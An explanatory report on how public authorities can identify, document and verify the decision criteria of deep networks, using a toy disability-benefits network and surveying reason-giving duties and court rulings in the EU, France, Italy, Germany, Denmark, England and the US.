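# Documenting and verifying the decision criteria of deep networks in public administration

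## Decision criteria in deep networks and accountability in public administration

A deep network is a computer model with many layers of simple numerical units, whose settings are learned from examples rather than derived from rules a programmer wrote. Public authorities use such networks to read medical images, match faces, rank cases for inspection and draft letters. An authority that acts on a network's output remains accountable for the result to the person it affects and, if that person goes to court, to a judge. It may have to show which properties of the case the output depended on, known as the decision criteria, and that the law and the relevant profession accept them as grounds for the decision. Because nobody writes these criteria into the network, someone has to identify them afterwards, document them and check that the documentation describes the network accurately.

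US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and rated 445 of them, or 12.3 per cent, as "high-impact", according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The label applies when the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects. The total includes plans, pilots and some retired systems, and excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

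Many of these systems are probably not deep networks. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, sorted 1,140 of the entries by technology. Classical and predictive machine learning, together with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), accounted for 46.6 per cent. The rest were computer vision and generative AI, which usually use deep networks. An exact count is impossible because agencies chose their technique from a fixed list. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, note that an option such as "classical machine learning" is less informative than the free descriptions of 2023, some of which named the method.

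### How a claim becomes a score

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office uses a network to score disability benefit claims and refuses any claim that scores above 0.50. The network gives one claim a refusal score of 0.80 based on the claimant's medical findings, work history and postcode, so the office refuses it. When the claimant asks why, the office can tell her the score at once, but to explain the score it has to know how the network computed it from those three inputs.

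Real networks have thousands to billions of settings, but a small one with two units between the inputs and the output is enough to show the arithmetic. The office first turns the file into numbers. Suppose medical findings are scored from 0 (no limitation on record) to 1 (severe limitation), and this claimant's score is 0.4. Work history is the share of the last ten years she spent in work, here 0.5. Postcode is 1 for the north of the city, where she lives, and 0 for everywhere else.

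Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The weight is a number that determines how strongly and in which direction the input affects the sum. An activation function then turns the sum into the unit's activation. One common function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

- First unit: (−1 × 0.4) + (1 × 0.5) + (2 × 1) − 0.1 = 2.0
- Second unit: (2 × 0.4) − (1 × 0.5) + (0 × 1) = 0.3
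- Output: (1 × 2.0) − (2 × 0.3) = 1.4

A final function converts 1.4 to a value between 0 and 1: 1 / (1 + e^−1.4) = 0.80. The two units in the middle form one layer. A deep network has many layers, each working on the activations of the layer before it. People at the office chose the threshold of 0.50, which is not part of this calculation, and they may have to defend that choice separately.

The weights come from training. Engineers start with random weights, run an old claim through the network and compare the score with the decision officials made at the time. A program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across all the old claims many times, until the errors stop shrinking. The result is a long table of numbers. It contains no rule such as "refuse if the claimant can still do seated work", because nobody wrote one. Even with full access to the table,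 a person can repeat the calculation exactly and still not know what kind of claim the network refuses. Brookings contrasts this with an ordinary database query, whose logic an administrator can trace step by step.

In the miniature network, a criterion is still easy to find. If the postcode changes from 1 to 0 and the rest of the file stays the same, the first unit drops to zero, the sum at the output becomes −0.6, and the score falls to 0.35. The office would now grant the claim. Postcode is therefore a decision criterion of this network, meaning a property of the case that can change the output when it changes. Medical findings are another, since raising them from 0.4 to 0.9 lowers the score to 0.25. In a network with millions of weights, a postcode affects the output through a great many units at once, and it may raise the score for some claimants and lower it for others.

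### Intended, behavioural and internal criteria

People involved with such a network may mean different things by its criterion. Its designers will probably describe the intended criterion, which for the benefits office is how far ill health limits a person's capacity to work. The behavioural criterion is whatever the output depends on, which in the miniature includes the postcode. The internal criterion is the way the network computes its output. In the miniature, one unit adds postcode to work history, a second sets medical findings against work history, and the output subtracts one unit's value from the other's.

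*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy experiment to show how easily a network can learn a different rule from the one intended. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always in the other two corners. A network could therefore succeed by using shape, the number of white pixels or location, and no test on pictures with the same layout could reveal which it used. The network did very well on such pictures but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned location. The paper calls this kind of rule a shortcut.

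Networks also learn shortcuts in serious applications. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

Claimants and courts will care mostly about the behavioural criterion. The internal criterion matters in practice because an office can test only a limited number of cases, and knowing how the network computes might help it learn about untested ones. Whether current methods can provide that knowledge is an empirical question.

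### Two networks with the same test results

Suppose the benefits office trains two networks on the same old claims. Network A's output depends only on medical findings, and network B's depends only on postcode. The clinic in the north of the city has always written thin reports, so in the office's files every claim with weak findings comes from the north and every claim with strong findings comes from elsewhere. Then a claimant from the north submits a thorough report from a specialist.

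| Claims | Medical findings | Postcode | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test files, first group | weak | north | refuse | refuse |
| Test files, second group | strong | elsewhere | grant | grant |
| New claimant | strong | north | grant | refuse |

The networks give the same answer on every test file, so the office could not have used accuracy or any other statistic from those files to tell which network it had.

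Networks can give the same answers by different criteria even when the data are untidy, as real files are. In experiments for *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), researchers deliberately made three image models rely on different visual clues, and the models still gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that such differences can also arise by chance. They kept the data and the type of model fixed and varied only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number from which a program generates the starting weights. The resulting networks did equally well on ordinary tests but diverged on stress tests, which probe a network with specially designed inputs. This held in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and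 predictions from health records.

D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained in the same way had different defects. Flawed data alone can't explain this, because it would have given all the networks the same defects. For the benefits office, this means that findings about this year's network do not carry over to next year's, even if the engineers retrain it on exactly the same files. How often the difference would hurt a claimant depends on how many new claims look unlike the old ones.

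### Documenting a criterion and verifying it

Documenting a decision criterion means stating which property the output depends on, in which direction and for what range of cases, and giving evidence for that statement. Verifying the criterion means running a test that could show the statement to be false. For example, an office might change only the postcode in a few thousand files and check whether the scores change.

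Documentation is easily confused with verification because a good file looks like proof. Suppose the office has a complete dossier on network B that lists its purpose ("assesses medical limitation"), training data, accuracy, responsible official and date of approval. The accuracy figure and the date are correct. The statement of purpose records what the designers intended, but a reader will take it for a description of what the network does, and nothing in the dossier would reveal the mistake.

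*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that runs the federal AI inventory, sets out what agencies must report. There are fields for the problem to solve, the outputs and the data, and, for deployed high-impact systems, also for testing, impact assessment and appeals. No field covers what the output depends on. The closest is a question about demographic variables, but it concerns what goes into the model, and a listed input may have a large effect on the output or none.

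Das and colleagues found that only 17.2 per cent of entries in the 2024 inventory reported complete documentation, and 16.3 per cent reported none. The 2025 questionnaire no longer included a question about documentation. These figures are based on what agencies chose to publish, so they may understate the documentation agencies hold internally.

### Deciding, scoring, flagging and drafting

The importance of a criterion depends on how the authority uses the output. In the invented claim, the network in effect decides, because the office refuses any claim that scores above 0.50. Elsewhere, an official weighs the score with other evidence. PATTERN, which estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. Das and colleagues point out that one branch of the Justice Department rated it high-impact and another did not.

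Other systems flag cases for attention. The US Social Security Administration uses one model to identify disability claims that are highly likely to be approved, so that staff can settle them quickly, and two others to mark claims with a high likelihood of error for closer review. These flags don't directly cause any claimant to lose a benefit, but, as Das and colleagues argue, the choice of who gets a quick approval and who gets scrutiny shapes the outcome before anyone has looked at the case. A system in any of these roles may or may not be a deep network.

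Systems that draft text are the newest group, and their use has grown fast. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 32 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. A draft letter has no single score to explain, but if it recommends refusal, one can still ask which facts in the file would have changed the recommendation.

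An official who signs every refusal that a network proposes leaves the decision to the network, even if the manual assigns it to the official. The US test of whether an output is the "principal basis" for a decision does not settle such cases well. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that this "can be really hard to tell" and that it is much easier to say whether the output is part of the process at all. Agencies placed 110 entries in a category for uses that they presumed to be high-impact and then judged not to be. Das and colleagues report that all 32 of the Justice Department's entries in that category carry the same one-sentence justification.

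### Reasons, review, discretion and professional standards

Legal reasons are the facts, rules and considerations an authority uses to justify a decision to the person affected and to a court. For the disability claim, they would include the legal definition of disability, the medical findings the office accepted, and why those findings do not meet the definition. Countries differ in what they require an authority to state.

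In judicial review, a court examines whether an authority acted lawfully but does not normally decide the claim afresh. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American courts could not match the expertise of agencies, and so came to rely on records, stated reasons and correct procedure instead of checking the substance of decisions. When judges do look at substance, they often ask whether the decision was plausible rather than whether it was right. A tidy file on network B might well pass that kind of review.

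Discretion is the room for choice that the law leaves to an official, for instance over how much weight to give an old injury. Courts can enforce its limits. When a network scores every claim with the same weights, its training has already fixed much of this weighing, perhaps without anyone at the office noticing that there was a choice to make.

A professional standard consists of the criteria and methods that a competent practitioner of a field is expected to apply. For example, a doctor who assesses capacity for work examines what the patient can do. A decision can be lawful without meeting the professional standard. A network that assessed disability by the number of pages in the medical file might break no law, but no doctor would accept page count as a measure of disability.

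Jacob Livingston Slosser, Henrik Palmer Olsen and Thomas Hildebrandt doubt that an authority needs to know a network's criteria in order to give legal reasons. In *Thoughts on the Black Box* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), they argue that the law has never required an account of what went on in a caseworker's brain and should not require the mathematics of a model either. The citizen's protection, in their view, is a statement of the legal basis that she can challenge. They limit the argument to routine decisions guided by past cases, and concede that it assumes the reasons authorities give today are good enough.

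They are right that a table of weights would be useless to the claimant. But a statement she can challenge helps her only if it gives the actual reason for the refusal. Suppose the office uses network B and its letter cites weak medical findings. She sends in a better report from a specialist. Network B returns the same score because it bases the score on where she lives, and she still lives in the north.

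## Establishing what the law requires the authority to show

A letter that cites weak medical findings when the network relied on postcode may be unlawful in one country and acceptable in another. Before anyone analyses the network, the office's lawyers therefore need to find out whether the office must give reasons, how detailed those reasons must be, what a court will examine if the claimant sues, and whether the law rules out some kinds of system. The answers determine which evidence about the network is worth collecting.

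What the authority must show depends on whether the law takes a reason to be a justification, meaning a set of facts and rules that supports the decision, or a cause, meaning whatever actually led to it. Suppose a claimant from the north has weak medical findings, but network B refuses her because of her postcode. The findings would justify the refusal even though they played no part in it. If the law requires only a justification, the office can write her an accurate letter about her health without knowing anything about the network, but to state the cause it would have to know how the network reached its decision.

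### Duties to give reasons

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's own institutions and agencies to give reasons for their decisions, and Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state their reasons. Neither provision is addressed to a national benefits office. The EU Court of Justice has long held that the statement must show the institution's reasoning clearly enough for the person to understand the decision and for a court to review it. The Court treats the adequacy of a statement separately from its correctness, so a clear statement can satisfy the duty even if it is wrong, and the person then has to challenge its substance. In practice, the duty is to supply a justification that a court can test, which need not be the actual cause of the decision. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on EU bodies that use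 AI to inform their decisions, concludes that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves some aspects unclear, and that neither data-protection law nor the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, filled the gaps.

German law comes closest to requiring an authority to state what actually caused its decision. Under section 39 of the Administrative Procedure Act, a written decision must state the main factual and legal grounds that moved the authority to make it, and the code that governs social benefits uses the same wording. Read literally, this makes a refusal letter defective if it cites medical findings that played no part in the refusal, even if the findings are accurate. Two other rules weaken this requirement. Authorities may omit reasons when they issue a decision automatically and the circumstances don't call for reasons, although the refusal of a disability claim usually does. And where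 the law leaves no discretion, a German court normally checks for itself whether the claimant meets the conditions, so it tends to uphold a correct decision even if the authority gave the wrong reasons.

Denmark's Public Administration Act requires authorities to state the legal rules, the main considerations that determined any use of discretion and, where necessary, the facts that carried significant weight. This wording concerns how the decision was actually made, which is hard to reconcile with the view of Slosser, Olsen and Hildebrandt that the law has never required an account of what went on in a caseworker's brain. Their view fits practice, though, because a court can read the file and the letter but cannot observe the caseworker's thinking.

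In France, an authority that refuses a benefit to which qualifying applicants are entitled must set out in writing the considerations of law and fact that form the basis of its decision. This statement could be only a justification, rather than an account of what caused the decision, but the cause matters when a court reviews the decision. Since the *Perrot* ruling of 1968, French administrative courts that find one of several grounds unlawful have asked whether the authority would have made the same decision on the others alone. The judge has to infer the answer when a person made the decision, but if a network made it, the office can change the input at issue, such as the applicant's postcode, and run the case again.

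Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) point out in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that English administrative law has no general duty to give reasons. Failing to give reasons for a consequential decision can sometimes be unlawful, however, and some statutes provide a right to them. A person who is refused a benefit, for example, can usually ask for written reasons. In judicial review, English courts mainly examine whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had the facts right, made the decision personally and avoided even the appearance of bias. The test of relevance depends on what the official actually took into account, so the causes of a decision may matter in court even when the law does not require the office to explain it.

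US federal courts set aside agency action that is arbitrary or capricious. Since *State Farm* (1983), an agency has had to show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made, and its action fails if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Courts judge the action by the reasons the agency gave at the time and normally don't inquire into what officials were thinking, so most of this review concerns justification. The Supreme Court went further in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), rejecting the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived. For disability claims under Social Security, a statute also requires an unfavourable decision to include a discussion of the evidence and the reasons for the decision, in understandable language.

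A benefits office might face the same objection if its own tests showed that the network relied on postcodes but its letters to claimants still cited medical findings. An office that never ran the tests would have no such evidence in its files. This kind of review therefore gives an authority some incentive not to test, unless the law requires it to.

### How detailed the reasons must be

*Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020) sorts European rules on decisions by private firms into four levels of detail. At the lowest level, a firm must name the main features behind a result, as online marketplaces must do for their rankings. At the second, it must disclose all the features used. Belgian insurers, for example, must disclose the criteria by which they divide customers into groups. At the third, the firm must explain how the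 features were combined to reach a particular decision. At the highest, it must provide the whole model. The paper's example is the power of financial regulators to demand information about a firm's trading algorithms.

For the miniature network in the disability case, an explanation at the lowest level might list postcode and medical findings. At the second level, it would add work history. At the third, it would describe how a northern postcode pushed the sum above the threshold despite some medical limitation, and at the fourth, it would give every weight. According to Bibal and colleagues, only readable models can meet the fourth level, since nobody can understand a neural network as a whole.

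Public authorities have a further duty to state all the factual and legal grounds for their administrative decisions. A judge must do this and also answer the parties' arguments. Bibal and colleagues note that machine learning was not designed to handle such grounds. If a network takes in a medical score of 0.4 and returns a refusal score of 0.80, neither number establishes that the claimant falls outside the legal definition of disability. An official has to make that connection, and the office should not expect a more detailed account of the network to do it.

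The score would be a poor legal ground for refusing a claim, because no ordinary benefits statute makes entitlement depend on scoring below 0.50. If the office cites the score as its reason, the claimant will ask what the score has to do with her capacity for work, and the answer depends on what the network responds to. Data-protection law gives her separate rights to information about automated decisions.

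### France: algorithms that revise their own rules

None of the three leading European rulings on automated decisions dealt with a working deep network, so we have to infer how they apply to one. Much depends on whether the network is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed after training until someone deliberately changes them. The benefits office's network is frozen, because engineers train it, fix its weights and use the same version for a year.

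The French ruling came before the statute took effect. In May 2018 a group of senators challenged a data-protection law that widened the power of authorities to make individual decisions based solely on an algorithm. They argued that officials would give up their duty to assess each case. They thought self-learning algorithms made this worse, because if an algorithm could revise its own rules, the administration would not know which rules it had applied, and no one could publish them in advance.

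In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the provision. It reasoned that the statute allowed authorities to assess a person by algorithm only under rules and criteria that the body responsible for the processing had defined in advance. The statute did not permit decisions without a legal basis or under rules other than those of existing law.

The judges pointed to three conditions. First, the decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the authority must describe the algorithm's main characteristics to the person affected on request. If secrecy prevents the authority from disclosing how the algorithm works, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis for a decision. Second, the person must be able to appeal within the administration, which then has to decide without relying on the algorithm alone. If the person later sues, the judge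 may demand the algorithm's characteristics. Third, the algorithm may not process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, political opinions or health.

Because the benefits office feeds medical findings into its network, the last condition alone would bar it in France from refusing a claim solely on the network's score, even if the model were perfectly readable.

For other decisions, the Conseil constitutionnel added that the responsible body must have sufficient command of the algorithm and its changes to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it was applied to them. It therefore held that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

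That prohibition does not cover a frozen network, because it can't revise anything while in use. Retraining is also permissible if the authority controls and validates the new version, but the ruling does not specify what validation has to cover. An accuracy check could miss a switch from relying on medical findings to relying on postcode, so validation must also compare the criteria of the old and new versions to be meaningful for the claimant.

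An office that freezes a network's weights fixes the decision criteria in advance, but it is doubtful that the office has defined those criteria if it doesn't know what they are. Freezing the weights also doesn't help the office explain in detail how it treated a particular claimant. Under this ruling, a frozen network is therefore lawful only if its operator can explain it, and the Conseil constitutionnel did not say how accurate or complete that explanation must be.

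### Italy: a rule that citizens and judges can understand

The Italian dispute arose from an algorithm that the education ministry used in 2015 to assign posts under a national recruitment plan for teachers. Several secondary-school teachers were offered posts far from home, in subjects or types of school they had never taught. A few weeks later, lower-ranked colleagues got the posts these teachers had wanted. Nobody could tell the teachers how the program had reached this result.

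In *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019), the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers. It favoured automation in principle, particularly for large numbers of standardised applications that require no discretion. It also held that an authority using a program is still bound by the principles that govern its other decisions. The program's rule remains an administrative rule, even in mathematical form, and must be public, reasonable and proportionate.

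The court therefore required that the algorithm be "knowable". The authority must be able to disclose who made it, how they developed it, how it produces decisions, what priorities it applies and which data count as relevant. The authority must also accompany the formula with an explanation that translates it into the underlying legal rule, in terms that citizens and judges can understand. The judge may then examine the whole process, from the construction of the program to the entry and validity of the data, and may also assess whether the rule itself is logical and reasonable.

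The ministry's inability to explain the assignments was enough to make the procedure defective, so the teachers did not have to find the faulty step in the program. The court added that the results appeared irrational and inconsistent with the statute, which required the ministry to go through each teacher's preferences in order. An authority can lose solely because it can't explain its system, which puts the claimant in a stronger position than if she had to prove that the network used her postcode.

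The April judgment had praised automation for tasks without discretion. The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), which concerned teachers' transfers, went further and found no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions, especially technical ones. It set two minimum guarantees: full knowledge of the algorithm and its criteria, and an identifiable public body that can check the logic and lawfulness of the result. The court also rejected commercial secrecy as an objection, because companies that supply tools for the exercise of public power must accept the transparency that comes with it.

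On this reasoning, Italian law does not exclude a frozen network. In its April judgment, the Consiglio di Stato even mentioned deep learning as a case where the authority particularly needs to test, update and refine the algorithm. But it also described the rule as one that people construct and the machine merely applies. This was true of a program that sorts teachers by rank and preference, whereas nobody writes a trained network's rule in this way. The benefits office could publish every weight without supplying the translation the court asked for.

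The authority could offer a summary, for example "the network refuses claims with few recorded limitations unless the claimant has been out of work for most of the last ten years". This summary might match the network's output in 95 per cent of cases. A judge would have to decide whether that counts as knowing the rule, particularly if the claimant belongs to the other 5 per cent. That question is difficult to dismiss because the April judgment requires the rule to give a reasonable answer in every possible case, including the most unlikely. D'Amour and colleagues found that equally accurate networks tend to diverge on unusual inputs.

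### The EU: passenger data and self-learning systems

The third ruling concerned airline bookings. An EU directive requires airlines to send booking data to police units in the member states, which screen passengers for possible involvement in terrorism or serious crime. A unit may compare the data with databases of wanted people or with "pre-determined criteria", such as a certain route combined with a late booking paid in cash. A human reviews every match before the unit passes it on. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged the national law that implemented the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the EU Court of Justice (CJEU). The CJEU upheld the directive because it interpreted the police powers restrictively, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

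In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU held that the word "pre-determined" excludes self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weighting, without human intervention or review.

On these words alone, a frozen network would be permissible, since it changes neither its criteria nor its weights by itself. But the Court gave a further reason, which also applies to frozen networks. Because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. This could make the human review pointless and deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court, especially against discrimination.

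Some commentators read the judgment as a de facto ban on machine learning in passenger screening. Janneke Gerards, in *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), calls the passage ambiguous and thinks it seems to allow machine learning under very strict conditions. She writes that an algorithm that people validate at a certain point in its training soon becomes outdated, but if it keeps updating itself on new data, people can easily lose control of how it works.

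A police unit could also use machine learning at an earlier stage, to search past cases for patterns. Officials would then examine each pattern and, if they found it relevant and lawful, write it down as a criterion. The program that screens passengers would apply only these written criteria. This arrangement fits the judgment better than a frozen network does, since under the directive the police units are meant to set and regularly review the criteria themselves. Gerards warns that human involvement may not prevent discrimination, because officials' own ideas of suspicious behaviour can rest on stereotypes. She puts more trust in the judgment's procedural safeguards.

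The criteria must take account of circumstances in the passenger's favour as well as those against, and even neutrally worded criteria must not put protected groups at a particular disadvantage. The authorities must enable the passenger to understand how the criteria and the program work, but need not let them see the criteria during the administrative procedure. If the passenger sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and the operation of the program, so a police unit that could show the judge only a match and a score would not meet this standard. The passenger must be able to examine the same material, except where state security is at stake.

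The CJEU was interpreting one directive, and it excluded self-learning systems because of a word that many other laws don't contain. The ruling may not apply at all to a national disability benefit. The argument about effective remedies applies more widely, because Article 47 of the Charter guarantees the right to one wherever authorities act within the scope of EU law.

### Systems that only support an official

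An authority might try to avoid these rulings by leaving the final decision to an official. This would largely work in France, since the Conseil constitutionnel considered only decisions based solely on an algorithm. An Italian authority could cite a further Consiglio di Stato ruling, no. 4857, quoted in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (Benelli, 2025). The ruling distinguishes an algorithmic decision from an algorithm that merely supports a decision still strictly entrusted to people, and places the second within the traditional use of computers as office aids. Italy's AI law of September 2025 also gives AI a supporting role in administrative decisions and makes a person responsible for the outcome.

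The distinction makes sense for a program that finds the right file or checks a sum. It is weaker for a network that recommends refusal, because an official who cannot judge the recommendation independently may simply sign it.

In the passenger case, the CJEU's reasoning covered the system even though the directive already required a person to review each match. The Court considered that an opaque program could make this review redundant. An official who can't tell why the program flagged a passenger has little to review. The same argument applies to a benefits officer who sees only the figure 0.80, whether or not the ruling binds her office.

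### Reviewing the process without explaining the model

Cobbe and colleagues propose a different approach, which they call reviewability. English courts have long reviewed human decisions by examining the process around them, without being able to inspect the decision-maker's thinking. On this view, courts with good records could, for the most part, review automated decisions the same way, without an explanation of how the model works.

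The proposal divides the process into four stages. The first, commissioning, covers defining the problem, assessing likely effects and buying the system. The second is building the model, which includes choosing and preparing data, training and testing. In the third, the authority uses the model to make decisions, which have consequences of their own. The fourth is investigation, through audits and disclosure. At each stage, the people responsible should record what a later reviewer would need to assess their choices. Cobbe and colleagues do not want them to record everything, because too many irrelevant or unreadable documents can hide a problem as effectively as a lack of documents.

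There is a good case for reviewability because many failures have little to do with the inside of a model. The benefits office might buy a network built for private insurance, train it on claims decided under an old law, or enter the wrong person's medical file. Ordinary records would reveal all of these mistakes, which an elaborate analysis of the network could miss. Records can also show whether an official delegated the decision or whether the office considered the effect on disabled people before it bought the system. Reviewability also means that claimants would not have to become experts in machine learning to defend their rights.

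The approach has problems when the legality of a decision depends on what the model relied on. English law forbids officials to take irrelevant considerations into account. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a court can check this by examining the factors the designers selected, the training data, the data entered for the decision, the outputs and possibly the model's inferences. They acknowledge the difficulty of proxies, which are data that carry information about something else. A model may use an irrelevant factor through a proxy even though nobody selected that factor.

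Suppose the benefits office removes postcode from the inputs after a complaint. The medical reports still carry the northern clinic's letterhead, and a network that reads them could learn to recognise it, much as the pneumonia network learned to recognise a hospital's metal token. The records would correctly show that the office had removed postcode, so a judge who looked only at the list of selected factors would conclude that location no longer mattered. To find out what the model inferred from the reports, the court would need someone to analyse the model, which reviewability was supposed to make unnecessary. The English Court of Appeal's *Bridges* ruling on police face recognition illustrates the same problem in discrimination law.

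The gap may be smaller than it seems, because these grounds of review concern the behavioural criterion and not the internal one. The office could swap the letterhead on a sample of old reports, as it could change postcodes, and a judge could understand the result without seeing the network's weights. The record of the process can include this test under the testing that Cobbe and colleagues already cover. Reviewability then still works for the grounds that concern reliance, provided somebody thought of the letterhead and ran the test. Such records offer no protection against criteria that nobody has thought of, which strengthens the case for looking inside the network.

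### From legal demands to evidence

The table lists what an authority might have to produce under the laws and rulings above. The evidence column is an inference from the legal texts, and a court might require more or less.

| Legal demand | Where it arises | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| State facts and rules that justify the result | EU duty to give reasons; French written reasons | Findings from the claimant's file, with an explanation of why they do or don't meet the legal definition. Evidence about the network is not strictly necessary. |
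| State the grounds that led to the decision | Wording of the German and Danish statutes | Tests that change one property of the claimant's file at a time and show which changes alter the result, together with a record of what the official added |
| Consider what is relevant and ignore what is not | English judicial review; US review for arbitrary action | The list of inputs, and tests of whether the output depends on irrelevant properties, including those that enter through proxies |
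| Define rules and criteria in advance | Conseil constitutionnel; CJEU on passenger data | A written statement of the criteria with a date before first use, a frozen version of the network, and tests showing that the network follows the statement |
| Prevent changes without human control | Conseil constitutionnel; CJEU on passenger data | A log of every retraining, with a comparison of criteria before and after and the name of the person who approved the new version |
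| Make the rule understandable to citizens and judges | Consiglio di Stato | A plain statement of the rule, with figures on how often it matches the network's output and where it fails, plus information on the developers, data and priorities |
| Let a court examine how the program works | Consiglio di Stato; CJEU | The exact version used, the data entered, the test records and a means of running the case again with changes |
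| Avoid direct and indirect discrimination | CJEU; English law | Results for different groups, and tests for proxies of protected characteristics |
| Keep the decision with a responsible official | Consiglio di Stato; English rule against delegation | Records of what the official saw, how often officials depart from the score, and the grounds on which they do so |
| Keep health and other sensitive data out of decisions based solely on an algorithm | Conseil constitutionnel | A complete list of inputs; if it includes such data, evidence that an official actually decided the case |

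## Choosing between a readable model and a network that needs later analysis

The type of model an office chooses determines much of what it can later document. A readable model is one whose entire calculation a person can follow, so the office can document the decision criteria by printing the model. If the office chooses a deep network, it has to analyze the network afterwards to find the criteria, and that analysis may fail.

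One readable model for tables of case data is the generalized additive model, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends as flexible and powerful. It uses a separate curve to convert each input into a number, then adds up the numbers. For the disability claim, medical findings of 0.4 might add 0.1, a work history of 0.5 might subtract 0.3, and a northern postcode might add 1.6. The sum is 1.4, which gives the same refusal score of 0.80 as the miniature network. An official who looked at the curves would notice the postcode's effect before the office refused anyone. Without the postcode, the sum would be −0.2 and the score 0.45, so the office would grant the claim.

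### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

The best-known argument for readable models comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. It has three premises:

1. An explanation that someone adds afterwards is a separate model that imitates the original. If it matched the original everywhere, the office could use it instead.
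2. Because it only imitates, it can be wrong, and users can't tell when.
3. Readable models often predict as well as opaque ones.

Rudin suggests that the law could forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

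She is right about imitations of a network, but an office can make true statements about a network without imitating it. "With a different postcode, this claim would have scored 0.35" is true of the miniature network, although it leaves out nearly everything else about that network. Her first premise therefore doesn't rule out tests that change an input and record the result.

An imitation can reproduce every output of the original model and still use a different criterion. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so the imitation could have used race to reproduce scores that COMPAS had calculated without it. It is just as easy to miss a criterion that the original does use. In the benefits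 office's old files, weak findings and northern postcodes always coincide, so an imitation built from medical findings alone would match network B perfectly on those files.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that approximate explanations can still be useful. People rely on human experts' explanations, even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgments either. The paper cites an experiment in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its input. In another, radiologists' accuracy in finding lung lesions rose by 4.7 percentage points when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray.

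That is a good reason to use such explanations in a hospital, where the doctor can look at the X-ray herself, but a weaker reason for a benefits office to rely on them in a refusal letter. An explanation that improves decisions on average may still give the wrong ground for a particular claimant's refusal. Hatherley and colleagues also accept that such explanations can't reliably reveal when a system relies on a spurious correlation.

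### Accuracy on tables of case data

Rudin's main evidence that readable models predict well comes from data on one Florida county, where three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This result is a reason to doubt the value of COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about deep networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand.

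Rudin also has a theoretical argument, which she says still needs confirmation. A finite set of data usually allows many different models of about equal accuracy, as D'Amour and colleagues found for deep networks, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably readable.

Broader comparisons mostly support her view for tabular data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. However, results depend heavily on which readable model one tries. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on a scale from 0 to 1 for seven datasets. On one of them, logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum, scored 0.701, against 0.716 for XGBoost, an opaque collection of many decision trees. On another, logistic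 regression scored only 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a single decision tree reached 0.932. An office that had tried only logistic regression on the second dataset would have overestimated how much lower a readable model had to score.

The office also cannot look up the best readable method in advance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods but did not compare them with opaque ones. It found no stable ranking on the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, such as grant or refuse. Methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train.

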